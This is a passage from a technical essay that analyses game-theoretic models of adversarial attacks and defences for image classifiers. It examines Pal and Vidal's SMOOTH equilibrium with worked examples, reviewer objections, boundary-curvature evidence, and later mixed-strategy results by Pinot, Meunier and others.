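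That is Lemma 3. Pal and Vidal define their defence, SMOOTH, as a uniform draw from the set of maximisers. Lemmas 2 and 3 together prove their theorem that FGM and SMOOTH form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker's payoff is 1 − 2φ(v\*), and robust accuracy is φ(v\*).

The defender does not need to draw a maximiser at random. As Pal and Vidal point out, all of them are equally good, so it can pick one and always use it. The equilibrium then consists of two pure strategies, unlike the one in the two-by-two table. The defender also does not need to keep the shift secret, because an attacker who discovers it will gain nothing and still use FGM.

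The proof depends much more on the defender's restriction to a single shift. Since no robust set is empty, a defender who knew each original x could pick a suitable vector for every point and keep every label. The only difficulty is that one vector must protect many points whose robust sets may not overlap.

Pal and Vidal observe that the defender wins completely if φ(v\*) = 1 and the attacker does if φ(v\*) = 0. Under their Lemma 1, however, the attacker can only come close to a complete win. Every point off the boundary has a whole region of shifts that protect it, so some shift must protect a positive share of the data. That share can be tiny if the boundary has many flat pieces facing different directions and most points lie very near one of them.

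For a single linear score, φ(v\*) is at least one half when ties count as safe, because the defender can shift every input by ε towards the side of the more common class, which protects all of that class. This guarantee has limited value, since the defender may achieve it by misclassifying much of the other class.

### A worked example

Let the inputs have two entries, with f(x) = x₁ and ε = 1. The boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. Half of the points are at least 2 away from it, 30% are at x₁ = 0.25 with label +1, and 20% are at x₁ = −0.25 with label −1.

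The distant points keep their labels under any permitted shift. For the points at 0.25, Lemma 1 requires 0.25 + v₁ − 1 ≥ 0, so v₁ must be at least 0.75. For those at −0.25, v₁ must be at most −0.75, so no shift satisfies both conditions.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy under FGM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | 100% | 50% |
| Shift of (0.75, 0) | 80% | 80% |
| Shift of (−0.75, 0) | 70% | 70% |
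| Fair coin between the two shifts | 75% | 75% |

The shift (0.75, 0) is optimal. It moves the points at 0.25 to 1, and FGM then brings them back to 0, a tie that is safe under Lemma 1. A shift with a first entry of 0.8 would leave them at 0.05. The second entry makes no difference, so every permitted vector with v₁ of at least 0.75 is a maximiser. The attacker's payoff is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, compared with 0 when the defender does nothing.

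The shift protects the 30% group, but it also moves the 20% group from −0.25 to 0.5, where the classifier labels it +1 even without an attack. Nothing in the payoff discourages this, because the game assumes that every input is attacked. If only a share p of inputs is attacked, accuracy is 1 − 0.5p without the shift and 0.8 with it, so the defender should leave the inputs alone if p is below 40%. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the framework would avoid defending where that harms ordinary inputs, and this payoff gives the defender no reason to do so.

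### What if the defender can look at the input?

Two NeurIPS reviewers objected to the single shift, even though a real defender doesn't know the original input or its label. One noted that median filters and other denoising methods change different inputs in different ways. The other argued that a defender can still use the received input's position relative to the boundary and the distribution of the data.

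A small change to the example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 30% group is at (0.25, 0) and the 20% group is at (−0.25, 100). The score doesn't depend on the second entry, so the best single shift still achieves 80%. But the attacker can move a point by only 1, so the defender can still tell from the second entry which group the point came from. The defender can then add 0.75 to the first entry for one group, subtract 0.75 for the other, and keep every label.

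In the original example, where both groups can have the same second entry, letting the defender look at the input wouldn't raise the guarantee, because the attacker could move both groups to the same place, such as x₁ = 0.1. The defender would be unable to tell them apart and could classify at most the larger group correctly, for a total of 80%. But FGM would no longer be the best attack. It moves the points at 0.25 to −0.75 and those at −0.25 to 0.75, so a defender who expected FGM could tell where each point came from and undo the attack. Lemma 2 therefore depends on both the flat boundary and the defender's inability to respond to the input.

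*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) calls the single-shift rule too strict and proposes Hedge Defense, which calculates a new vector for each input. It moves the input in the direction that increases the classifier's loss summed over all classes, on the theory that the wrong label chosen by an attacker is usually less stable than the correct one. Hedge Defense raised the robust accuracy of one image classifier from 63.17% to 66.38%, but an attack designed with the defence in mind reduced that to 65.78%. These measurements don't guarantee robustness against other attacks. The paper also notes that an input just on the positive side of a boundary may be a natural positive or an attacked negative, and that no classifier can tell which.

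### Why SMOOTH is not Gaussian smoothing

Pal and Vidal call their defence "Randomized Smoothing", but a NeurIPS reviewer warned that most readers would take the name to mean a different method. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed that more usual method as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a stronger guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender adds Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, to many copies of an input. The smoothed classifier then returns the label that the original classifier gives most often to the noisy copies.

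Cohen and colleagues prove that taking the majority label over noisy copies of an input does not change the labels of a linear two-class classifier. The noise is symmetric, so more than half of the copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the input. In the worked example, FGM moves a point from 0.25 to −0.75, so most of its noisy copies are negative and the smoothed classifier mislabels it. Robust accuracy stays at 50% however much noise the defender adds, whereas SMOOTH reaches 80% because it moves points in a chosen direction.

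Gaussian smoothing works with any classifier, whether or not its boundary is flat, and gives each prediction a certified radius within which no perturbation can change the smoothed label. For a linear classifier, this radius equals the distance to the boundary. For an ImageNet classifier, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of predictions as correct under any ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 0.5. SMOOTH cannot provide a comparable guarantee when the boundary bends within reach of the data.

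*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* wrongly describes SMOOTH as drawing uniformly from all permitted shifts, and cites the theorem in support of adding random noise to inputs. The theorem supports only a draw from the maximisers of φ. In the worked example, a uniform draw from the whole disc of permitted shifts has a 7% chance of protecting the 30% group and the same chance of protecting the 20% group. The expected robust accuracy is about 54%, barely better than with no defence.

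Later work has also overstated the breadth of the result. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) accurately place the equilibrium in "a restricted additive-noise model", but say that their own theorems generalise it. Their main theorem is that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a hidden watermark in the classifier, a defence, or an attack that fools every defender with given computing resources. Their defender may reject suspicious inputs, and their payoff, as they acknowledge, is slightly different. The theorem covers many more attacks and defences, but it does not specify which shift a defender should use.

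### Finding the shift from data

The defender needs the whole distribution of the data to calculate φ, but in practice has only n examples. Pal and Vidal replace φ(v) with φₙ(v), the share of the n examples whose robust sets contain v, and look for the shift that maximises it.

With one example, the defender picks the shortest shift in that example's robust set. With two, the defender checks whether the robust sets overlap and, if they do, picks a shift from the overlap. Each further example adds a flat surface that cuts the ball of possible shifts into more regions, and φₙ is constant within each region. The number of regions can double with each surface, from four with two surfaces to eight with three, until there are as many examples as input entries. After that it grows more slowly, but by then there are far too many regions to check.

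A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that satisfying as many linear constraints as possible is NP-hard in general. Pal and Vidal use an approximate search. They write each example's condition as α ≥ 0, where α = y(f(x) + ∇f(x)·v) − ε‖∇f(x)‖, and replace the yes-or-no count with min(max(0, α), 1), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. They then improve v in small steps, returning it to the ball whenever it leaves.

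This search can get stuck because the replacement score is flat at zero for every unprotected point, so a small step towards protecting such a point may not improve the score. In the worked example with no shift, α is −0.75 for both nearby groups and at least 1 for the distant points. No small step from there improves the score, although a larger one would raise robust accuracy from 50% to 80%. The result can therefore depend on where the search begins. Still, the shifts found in the experiments raised accuracy under attack.

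Even a perfect search would find the best shift for the n examples, which may not be the best for new data. Call this shift vₙ\*. The loss from using it is at most twice the largest error in estimating φ:

φ(v\*) − φ(vₙ\*) ≤ 2 maxᵥ |φₙ(v) − φ(v)|.

The factor of two appears because the sample may make the truly best shift look worse than it is and the chosen one look better. To limit the error, Pal and Vidal use a standard result from learning theory. It says that the expected largest error is at most 2√(2 log S / n), where S is the greatest number of different groups of examples that the available shifts can pick out. Shifts in the same region protect the same examples, so S is no larger than the number of regions. For inputs with m entries, this grows like nᵐ, and the bound becomes

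4√(m log n / n).

It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so with enough data the defender will eventually choose a nearly optimal shift.

"Enough" is a great deal for images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 12,665 training images of 0s and 1s, and each has 784 pixels. The bound is then

4√(784 × 9.45 / 12,665) ≈ 3.1.

Since φ is a share, no estimate of it can be wrong by more than 1, so a bound of about 3.1 is uninformative. The loss from using vₙ\* could be twice the error, which makes its bound about 6.1. A more careful count of the regions reduces 3.1 to about 1.4, which is still above 1. The published formula falls below 1 only at around 150,000 images and reaches 0.1 at about 21 million. Pal and Vidal report that the error shrank faster than this in their experiments, and they expect that the analysis can be sharpened.

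The bound also concerns an average over possible samples, and one NeurIPS reviewer would have preferred a statement about how likely the chosen shift is to be nearly optimal. After the rebuttal, the reviewer discussed a version in which the loss stays close to its bound, which is false if, for example, the loss is always zero. A one-sided version holds because, with high probability, the largest error is not much above its average, and the loss is at most twice the largest error. For 12,665 images, the largest error is extremely unlikely to exceed its average by more than 0.02, so nearly all of the weakness is in the bound on the average.

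Both difficulties disappear if the classifier really is linear. Every ∇f(x) is then the same vector w, and a shift matters only through w·v, the amount it adds to the score. Each example gives a single threshold that this amount must stay above or below. The defender can sort the n thresholds and try each one, which takes almost no time. The thresholds divide the possible values of w·v into at most n + 1 groups, so S is at most n + 1 however many pixels the images have. For the same 12,665 images, the bound on the expected error falls from 3.1 to about 0.08.

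## Does the result apply to a real neural network?

Pal and Vidal argue that their theorem carries over from the linear approximations to the classifier itself if no data lie within 2ε of a curved part of the decision boundary. They offer a geometric argument and a set of plots to show that neural networks can meet this condition.

### The case for flat boundaries

The geometric argument concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the score is a linear function of the image. The decision boundary therefore consists of flat pieces and bends only where two pieces meet. The bends have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, so a point drawn from a smooth distribution has no chance of landing exactly on one. Pal and Vidal therefore consider it reasonable to assume that no data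 lie very close to a bend.

The plots come from earlier work by David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Each plot shows a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, centred on one image. One axis is the FGM direction and the other is a random direction perpendicular to it. Pal and Vidal describe the boundaries in these slices as approximately linear.

The slices extend only ε to each side, while the condition concerns everything within 2ε. A CIFAR-10 image also has 3,072 entries, so each slice covers one of 3,071 directions perpendicular to FGM, and a random direction is a favourable choice. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They found notably more of it among the directions in which the boundary is closest to the image, where an attacker would look, than among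 random directions.

Pal and Vidal also cite work from 2019, including a paper by Qin and colleagues, that made networks more robust by encouraging them to be locally linear. That work suggests training can make networks more locally linear, but it provides little evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

### How much data lies near a bend?

One NeurIPS reviewer accepted that the bends have measure zero but objected that the theorem also has to exclude every point close to a bend. The reviewer saw no reason why those points could not cover a large part of the space of images. According to the reviewer, Pal and Vidal replied that this was an open research question. A second reviewer, who defended the game as a decent first step, also wanted a proof. The meta-reviewer also found the case for some of the paper's assumptions unconvincing.

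A simple example supports the reviewers. Suppose the entries of each data point are independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the boundary includes the planes x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. These meet at a right angle where both entries are zero. The distance from a point to this bend is √(x₁² + x₂²), whatever its other entries are, and the probability that it is less than 2ε is

1 − exp(−(2ε)²/2) = 1 − exp(−2ε²).

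The condition therefore excludes 39% of the data at ε = 0.5 and 0.5% at ε = 0.05. These shares are the same in any number of dimensions, but the budget becomes smaller relative to the length of a typical point as the number of dimensions grows. With 784 entries, as in an MNIST image, a typical point in this example has a length of about 28, so a budget of 0.5 is less than 2% of its length. A single bend still excludes 39% of the data at that budget.

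If the boundary has 100 such bends, each in a different pair of entries, the excluded share of the data at ε = 0.05 rises from 0.5% to at least 39%.

The decision boundary of a large network can bend in many places. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) calculated how often the slope of a ReLU network's score changes when the weights are still random. For a given depth, the expected number of changes along a line segment grows roughly in proportion to the number of units. For a network with a single input and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, with a variance of 2 for the weights and 1 for the biases, their formula gives about 608 changes between −1 and 1. With more inputs, these changes happen along surfaces, and the decision boundary can bend wherever it crosses one.

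Training moves these surfaces. On a breast cancer dataset, Özkan and Hirsch found that trained networks had fewer switching units than untrained ones along segments between two points of the same class, and more along segments between points of different classes. They also describe earlier work by Humayun and colleagues, in which the linear regions moved away from the data and towards the decision boundary late in training. This helps the linear approximation around points deep inside their class but weakens the measure-zero argument, because the places where the score changes slope seem to collect at the boundary.

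Still, the 2ε condition is stricter than necessary, since it applies equally to a one-degree bend and a right angle. A boundary that turns by one degree departs from its flat extension by at most about 7% of ε within the players' reach, and this changes the outcome only for points that end up between the two. In a large network each unit usually contributes little to the score, so many of the bends may be this slight. How sharply the boundary bends near the data therefore matters more than whether it bends.

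### When the boundary is flat but the approximation is wrong

The NeurIPS reviewer who defended the game also raised a problem that occurs even when the boundary has no bends. A network may place one class in a band between two parallel boundary planes, with the other class on both sides.

For example, let the input be a single number and the score be f(x) = 0.5 − |x|. The classifier outputs +1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and −1 elsewhere. Take the point x = 0.2 and a budget of ε = 1. The score there is 0.3 and falls by 1 for each unit that x rises, so the linear approximation at an input x′ is 0.5 − x′. This approximation has the correct boundary at 0.5 but lacks the one at −0.5.

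Lemma 1 requires 0.3 − v − 1 ≥ 0, so in the linearised game every shift v ≤ −0.7 protects the point against all attacks. On the real classifier, v = −0.7 moves the point onto the second boundary, and any larger shift in that direction moves it past that boundary.

With v = −1, the point moves to −0.8, where the classifier mislabels it even without an attack. Because the linear approximation has its only boundary on the right, FGM then adds 1, which returns the point to 0.2 and restores the correct label. Although the attacker would have succeeded by doing nothing, anyone who tested this defence only against FGM would conclude that it works.

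No other shift protects the point. To be safe from every attack, the point would have to end up at least ε from both boundaries, which requires a band at least 2ε wide. Here 2ε is 2 and the band is 1 wide. The attacker can therefore beat any fixed shift, but the defender can also answer any fixed attack with a shift that saves the label. One player always has a reason to switch, as in the two-by-two table, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

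The defender can misjudge which points are robust even when there is a single flat boundary, because Pal and Vidal's payoff uses the gradient at the data point instead of the gradient at the boundary. Suppose the score is f(x) = tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at x = 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. At x = 2 the score is 0.96 and the slope is only 0.07, so the linear approximation puts the boundary about 13.6 away, when it is 2 away. With a budget of 3, the point counts as safe in the linearised game without any shift, yet FGM moves it to −1 and flips its label. FGM still moves the point in the right direction here, but the defender's robust set is wrong. Something similar can happen in a ReLU network when units switch on or off between the data point and the boundary.

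The linearised game predicts every outcome correctly only if the score and its linear approximation have the same sign everywhere within 2ε of each data point. This is not quite the same as requiring a flat boundary near the data.

### What happened in Pal and Vidal's experiments?

Pal and Vidal trained a four-layer ReLU network to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST. They tested it against FGM and a version of PGD that takes ten steps of length ε and rescales the total perturbation to length ε after each step. For every combination of attack and defence, they measured the accuracy of both the real network and its linear approximations.

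| Attack | Defence | Accuracy on the linearised model | Accuracy on the true network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| FGM | None | 48.3% | 63.0% |
| FGM | SMOOTH | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| PGD | None | 85.6% | 47.7% |
| PGD | SMOOTH | 99.1% | 75.1% |

The linearised results agree with the theorem. Against SMOOTH, an attacker who switches from FGM to PGD raises the defender's accuracy from 94.5% to 99.1%. On the true network, the same switch lowers accuracy from 95.6% to 75.1%, so FGM is not a best response to SMOOTH there, and the two do not form an equilibrium.

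Without a defence, the two accuracy columns differ by 14.7 points for FGM and by 37.9 points for PGD. They would be identical if the linear approximations had the right sign everywhere within the players' reach. If the score were also linear there, PGD would do no better than FGM, because every step would point the same way. Pal and Vidal explain that PGD follows the gradients of the true network and so does badly when they score it on the linearised one. That explains which column is higher, but a gap this large also means that the approximation is poor for many of these images. A NeurIPS reviewer cited the 37.9 points as a reason to doubt that the payoff was meaningful, and still leaned towards rejection after the rebuttal.

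SMOOTH still helps on the true network, although the theorem doesn't cover that network. It raises accuracy by 32.6 points under FGM and by 27.4 under PGD. The PGD gain may be overstated, because Pal and Vidal calculated the perturbation for the original image and added the defender's shift afterwards. In their game, the attacker knows the defender's strategy, and on a curved boundary an adaptive attack that starts from the shifted image might reduce accuracy below 75.1%.

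They also compared SMOOTH only with no defence, so we can't tell from the results whether a different shift would do better on the true network. They don't report how often the shifted network is right when nobody attacks, although a shift can lower that accuracy. They also don't state the budget ε, which a reviewer had asked for. It matters because a larger ε makes the condition harder to meet.

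The same reviewer asked whether other pairs of digits and other datasets would give similar results. The published paper has averages over all 45 pairs of classes in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. Under FGM, SMOOTH raises average accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% on MNIST and from 47.4% to 67.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Under PGD, SMOOTH raises the average from 71.9% to 94.0% on MNIST and from 74.7% to 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The pair 0 and 1 was therefore unusually easy to defend, with an accuracy of 94.5% under FGM compared with the MNIST average of 71.2%.

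These averages all come from the linearised model, where the theorem already implies that PGD cannot beat FGM. They show that the approximate search for a helpful shift usually succeeds, but they are no evidence that the networks are flat. The reviewer had also suggested testing a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where more of the images might lie in the regions the theorem excludes. Pal and Vidal report no such test.

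### Are adversarially trained networks flatter?

Recent measurements suggest that adversarially trained networks usually have flatter decision boundaries. Paiton and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other trained on images attacked with a budget of 0.5. For 50 test images, they looked for nearby boundary points in ten perpendicular directions and calculated how sharply the boundary curves at each point. The adversarially trained network's boundaries were clearly flatter. The type of training made much more difference than the architecture or accuracy.

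Neither network had a truly flat boundary. At every point Paiton and colleagues measured, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. They used ELUs, smooth relatives of ReLUs, in these networks because the boundary of a ReLU network has zero curvature on each flat piece and no defined curvature at the bends. They left non-smooth networks to future work.

Paiton and colleagues' search for boundary points also tests whether the boundaries are flat. If one direction is the shortest path to a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image could have up to nine flat boundaries around it, and an exact search would find at most nine mutually perpendicular directions that lead to an error. They found 50 for each of 100 images and then stopped looking. Their search is approximate,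 which might account for a few extra directions, but 41 are hard to explain unless the boundaries curve.

With a fixed budget of ε = 0.5, the condition concerns everything within a distance of 1 from an image. For the ordinary network, all 100 images had ten of these perpendicular directions leading to an error within 0.5. For the adversarially trained network, only 19% had ten within 1. For about 40%, the search found no boundary within 1, so there is no known bend there either. Adversarial training thus makes more images meet the condition, partly by flattening the boundary and partly by moving it away.

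In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) took 50 random samples around each MNIST image, within an ℓ∞ budget, and recorded what share of a network's ReLU units switched. Adversarial training greatly reduced this share compared with ordinary training. Certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss, reduced it further, in one comparison by a factor of three. Mao and colleagues connect this with the use of a weak one-step attack in certified training, where it works about as well as stronger attacks. One would expect this if these networks are nearly linear around the data, as Lemma 2 requires. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier work that found a sudden drop in the number of linear regions near the training data, which coincided with better robustness.

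Finding few switches within the budget doesn't guarantee that the boundary is flat within 2ε, because one unit can have a large effect and sampling can miss some switches. The networks with the fewest switches can also be much less accurate. For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Mao and colleagues report clean accuracies of 48% to 54% for certified training, about 79% for adversarial training and 91% for ordinary training. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, certified training lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

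Some adversarial training makes the problem worse. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that takes little computation and trains only on one-step attacks, using the ℓ∞ counterpart of FGM. Early in training, the loss is roughly linear around each image, and PGD does little more damage than a single step. Then, often within one pass through the training data, the boundary curves around the original and attacked images, leaving a misclassified region between them. Accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises and can even exceed clean accuracy. The single step passes over the misclassified region, much as FGM moved the point back into a correctly classified region in the example with two boundaries.

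Teymourian and colleagues can predict this collapse by comparing the gradient of the loss before and after the attacker's step. With a linear two-class score, the two gradients would point in the same direction. In one run on CIFAR-10, the gradients began to agree less about 50 training batches before the accuracies under FGM's counterpart and PGD visibly separated. A defender could use the same comparison to find images near which the linear approximation is unreliable, although agreement at two points would not prove that the approximation holds throughout the 2ε ball.

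None of these measurements gives the share of data that meets Pal and Vidal's condition, and that share depends heavily on the budget ε. A boundary with curvature κ departs from a flat one by about κs²/2 at a distance s to the side. When s = 2ε, this error is 2κε², or 2κε as a fraction of the budget. The fraction does not change if adversarial training reduces the curvature to a fifth but the network then faces a budget five times as large. An adversarially trained network is therefore likely to come closer to the condition than an ordinary one at the same budget, but it may be no closer at the larger budget it has to withstand.

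## Which equilibria exist for two classes when the boundary can have any shape?

Other researchers drop Pal and Vidal's assumption that the boundary is flat. They let the defender choose a classifier with a boundary of any shape, and they count the errors it actually makes. Whether an equilibrium exists then depends mainly on how attacks are penalised and which classifiers the defender may choose.

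In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Rafael Pinot and colleagues study a two-class game of this kind. The defender picks any classifier whose score is a continuous function of the input. For each label, the attacker picks a rule that moves every input by at most ε. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the error rate under attack. Pinot and colleagues assume that both labels can occur near every possible input.

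### A pure equilibrium when attacks are free

Suppose each input is a single number and the two classes are equally common. Both classes follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, with mean −1 for label −1 and mean 1 for label +1. The attacker's budget is 0.5. Without an attacker, the best boundary is at 0 and gives an error rate of 15.9%.

If the attacker now moves every point by 0.5 towards the other class, the means become −0.5 and 0.5 and the error rate rises to 30.9%. The best boundary is still at 0, so the defender has no reason to change it. The attacker has no reason to change either, because no attack on a boundary at 0 causes more errors than pushing every point towards the other class's side.

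Pinot and colleagues illustrate this equilibrium with two Gaussians and call it trivial. The attacker moves even the points that the classifier already gets wrong and those too far from the boundary to flip. For a self-driving car, this would mean altering every image the camera might take on any trip, which they consider highly unrealistic.

### Why a small cost removes it

They therefore penalise the attacker for moving points. Under the "mass penalty", the attacker loses λ times the share of points it moves, which represents a limit on queries to the classifier. Under the "norm penalty", it loses λ times the average distance moved. Both λ and the budget are below 1, so the attacker always gains more from flipping a label than it loses to the penalty.

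If the boundary is at 0, the attacker now moves only the correctly classified points within 0.5 of it. It can move them anywhere across the boundary under the mass penalty, but it moves them only as far as the boundary under the norm penalty, because a score of zero counts as an error. The error rate is still 30.9%, but the attacker incurs a penalty for moving 15% of the points instead of all of them.

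The defender can exploit this saving. The strip from 0 to 0.5 no longer contains any points with label +1, because the attacker has moved them all out, but it still contains the 9.2% of the −1 class that started there. The defender's best response gives each region the label that is more common there after the attack, so it relabels this strip as −1 and, by symmetry, the strip from −0.5 to 0 as +1. If the attacker moves points by exactly 0.5, relabelling both strips reduces the error rate from 30.9% to 6.7%. This is lower than the rate without an attacker, because the attack has separated the nearby points by class.

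But the new classifier has boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. An attacker who knows this can raise its error rate to 50%, which gives the defender a reason to change classifiers again.

The general proof follows the same steps. The attacker's best response to any classifier moves all points of one class out of a strip along the boundary. Points of the other class remain there, so the defender gains by relabelling part of the strip. No classifier is therefore a best response to the best attack on it, and the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

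When attacks carry no penalty, the attacker can keep the defender from relabelling the strip by moving points with label +1 into it from between 0.5 and 1, so that they remain more common there than points with label −1. These moves don't flip any labels, so if they carry even a tiny penalty, the attacker does better not to make them.

The proof relies on both classes occurring near the boundary. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the defender can put the boundary in the middle of the gap and make no errors under any attack. The attacker's best response is then to leave every point where it is, so the game has a pure equilibrium.

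The proof also assumes that the classifier has a boundary. Suppose both classes have the same distribution, but 60% of the points have label +1. A classifier that always answers +1 is the best reply to an attacker who does nothing, and doing nothing is the best reply to that classifier. This pair of strategies is also a pure equilibrium, although the theorem as Pinot and colleagues state it makes no exception for such cases.

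### How a mixture can beat a fixed classifier

Pinot and colleagues then prove that, with either penalty, a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier, though this proof also needs points near a boundary. For the mass penalty, they start with a classifier h₁, find the best attack on it, and construct a second classifier h₂ that relabels a strip that this attack empties. The defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise, where α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

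In the Gaussian example, relabelling only the strip from 0 to 0.5 moves the boundary to 0.5. The mixture therefore has its boundary at 0 with probability α and at 0.5 otherwise. For α = 0.6, the table gives the attacker's best payoff, which is the error rate minus the penalty for attacking.

| Defence | Free attacks | Mass penalty with λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary always at 0 | 30.9% | 23.4% |
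| Boundary at 0 (60%) or 0.5 (40%) | 31.7% | 18.5% |

With the penalty, most of the mixture's advantage comes from points with label −1 just below 0. Against the fixed boundary, the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.5 to turn such a point into a certain error, for a net gain of 0.5. Against the mixture, moving the point into the strip produces an error only 60% of the time, so the net gain is 0.1.

The mixture also makes points with label +1 between 0.5 and 1 newly vulnerable. An attack on one of these points succeeds 40% of the time but carries a penalty of 0.5, so the attacker doesn't attack them. If attacks carry no penalty, the attacker attacks these points too, and the mixture does worse than the fixed boundary.

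Pinot and colleagues based a training method on this proof. They trained one network adversarially and a second on attacked images that fooled the first, and used the second for 20% of answers. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's robust accuracy under PGD adapted to it was 55%, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network, while clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. The theorem doesn't cover this test, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found such mixtures more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed.

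### Why Pal and Vidal still find a pure equilibrium

Pal and Vidal's defender cannot relabel a strip with a single shift, and their attacker pays nothing to move a point.

Their result depends on the attacker facing no penalty for moving points. Their game had a pure equilibrium in the earlier worked example, where 30% of the points were at 0.25, 20% were at −0.25 and the rest were far from the boundary. Suppose the attacker now incurs a small penalty for each point it moves. If the defender uses the shift of 0.75, the attacker can't flip the first group, and the classifier already gets the second group wrong, so the attacker does nothing. The defender then does best to drop the shift, which raises accuracy to 100%. The attacker responds by attacking both groups, accuracy falls to 50%, and the defender does best to shift again. This example therefore has no pure equilibrium, even though the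 classifier is linear.

There may be no pure equilibrium even when attacks carry no penalty. In the three-point example by Meunier and colleagues, attacks are unpenalised, yet neither of the defender's two classifiers belongs to a pure equilibrium. The gradients of the two classifiers point in opposite directions, so no single attack is best against both. FGM is the best attack against all of Pal and Vidal's shifts because they leave the gradient unchanged.

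### When both sides may randomise

Meunier and colleagues prove a minimax theorem for almost any set of classifiers, with boundaries of any shape and any number of classes. The defender chooses a probability distribution over the classifiers. For each data point, the attacker chooses a probability distribution over the positions within ε of it, with no penalty for moving the point. The loss must be bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition. A count of errors satisfies this condition when the classifiers are networks with continuous activation functions.

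The theorem states that the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest expected loss the attacker can guarantee, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero. This holds mainly because expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, as in the two-by-two table. With infinitely many options, the proof also requires the attacker's set of strategies to be compact, which roughly means that a sequence of permitted attacks cannot converge to a forbidden one.

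The attacker always has a strategy that achieves the value of the game. The defender can get arbitrarily close to that value but may not reach it. So for any δ above zero, an approximate equilibrium exists, in which neither side can gain more than δ by changing strategy alone. An exact equilibrium exists if some mixture of classifiers achieves the defender's minimum, which is always the case when the defender has a finite list of classifiers.

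For infinite families of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues prove that an exact equilibrium exists if the set of parameters is compact and the loss cannot jump upwards when a sequence of classifiers reaches its limit. A loss that counts errors can violate the second condition. Every classifier in a sequence may get a point right while the boundary of the limiting classifier passes through that point, and a point on the boundary counts as an error.

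As in the two-by-two table, a zero gap means that the defender loses nothing by announcing its probabilities. It also lets the defender judge how much better it could do. If a mixture guarantees an error rate of at most 32%, and some attack causes an error rate of at least 30% for every permitted classifier, no other mixture can improve the guarantee by more than two points. With a duality gap, these two bounds might differ even when both players had found their best strategies. Both bounds are hard to calculate, since the first requires the strongest attack on the mixture and the second requires the best classifier for the attacked data. The value of the game may still be a high error rate.

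Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap is zero even without randomising when the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the permitted parameters form a convex set. The defender can replace a mixture with the single classifier that has the average parameters, because its loss is no higher than the mixture's average loss. The result covers the hinge loss of the linear classifiers in earlier games, but not a count of errors.

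### Searching for the mixture

When the defender has a finite list of L classifiers, the worst-case loss is a convex function of their L probabilities. Meunier and colleagues' first algorithm starts with equal probabilities. In each round it finds a nearly optimal attack on the current mixture, measures every classifier's loss under that attack, and shifts probability away from those with high losses. If losses are at most M and the attack is accurate to within δ, the best mixture found in T rounds has a worst-case loss within 2δ + 2M√(L/T) of the minimum. With ten classifiers, a perfect attack and M = 1, this bound falls to 0.05 after 16,000 rounds.

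Finding the best attack is usually NP-hard, so a second algorithm samples random perturbations of each point and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The approximation improves as a smoothing parameter α shrinks, but the bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/α), which is about 22,000 when M = 1 and α = 0.1.

With neural networks, the defender has to train the classifiers as well as choose their probabilities. Meunier and colleagues alternate between two steps, training a randomly chosen network on attacks against the whole mixture and then updating the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack by more than one percentage point over standard adversarial training, without reducing clean accuracy. A mixture of four networks took about twelve times as long to train.

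Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* that this procedure may not find an equilibrium. Their algorithm, FRAT, updates a fixed number of models in every round. It takes a gradient step on each model's parameters and gives more weight to models with lower losses. The attacker adds random noise to the steps of PGD, which produces a random sample of strong perturbations instead of the single worst one.

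Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of FRAT converges to a mixed equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is how long it has run. The idealised version updates continuously and can spread probability over all possible parameters. The actual algorithm takes discrete steps with a limited number of models, so the proof supports its design but doesn't guarantee that it converges to an equilibrium.

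### Why one deterministic classifier can be enough

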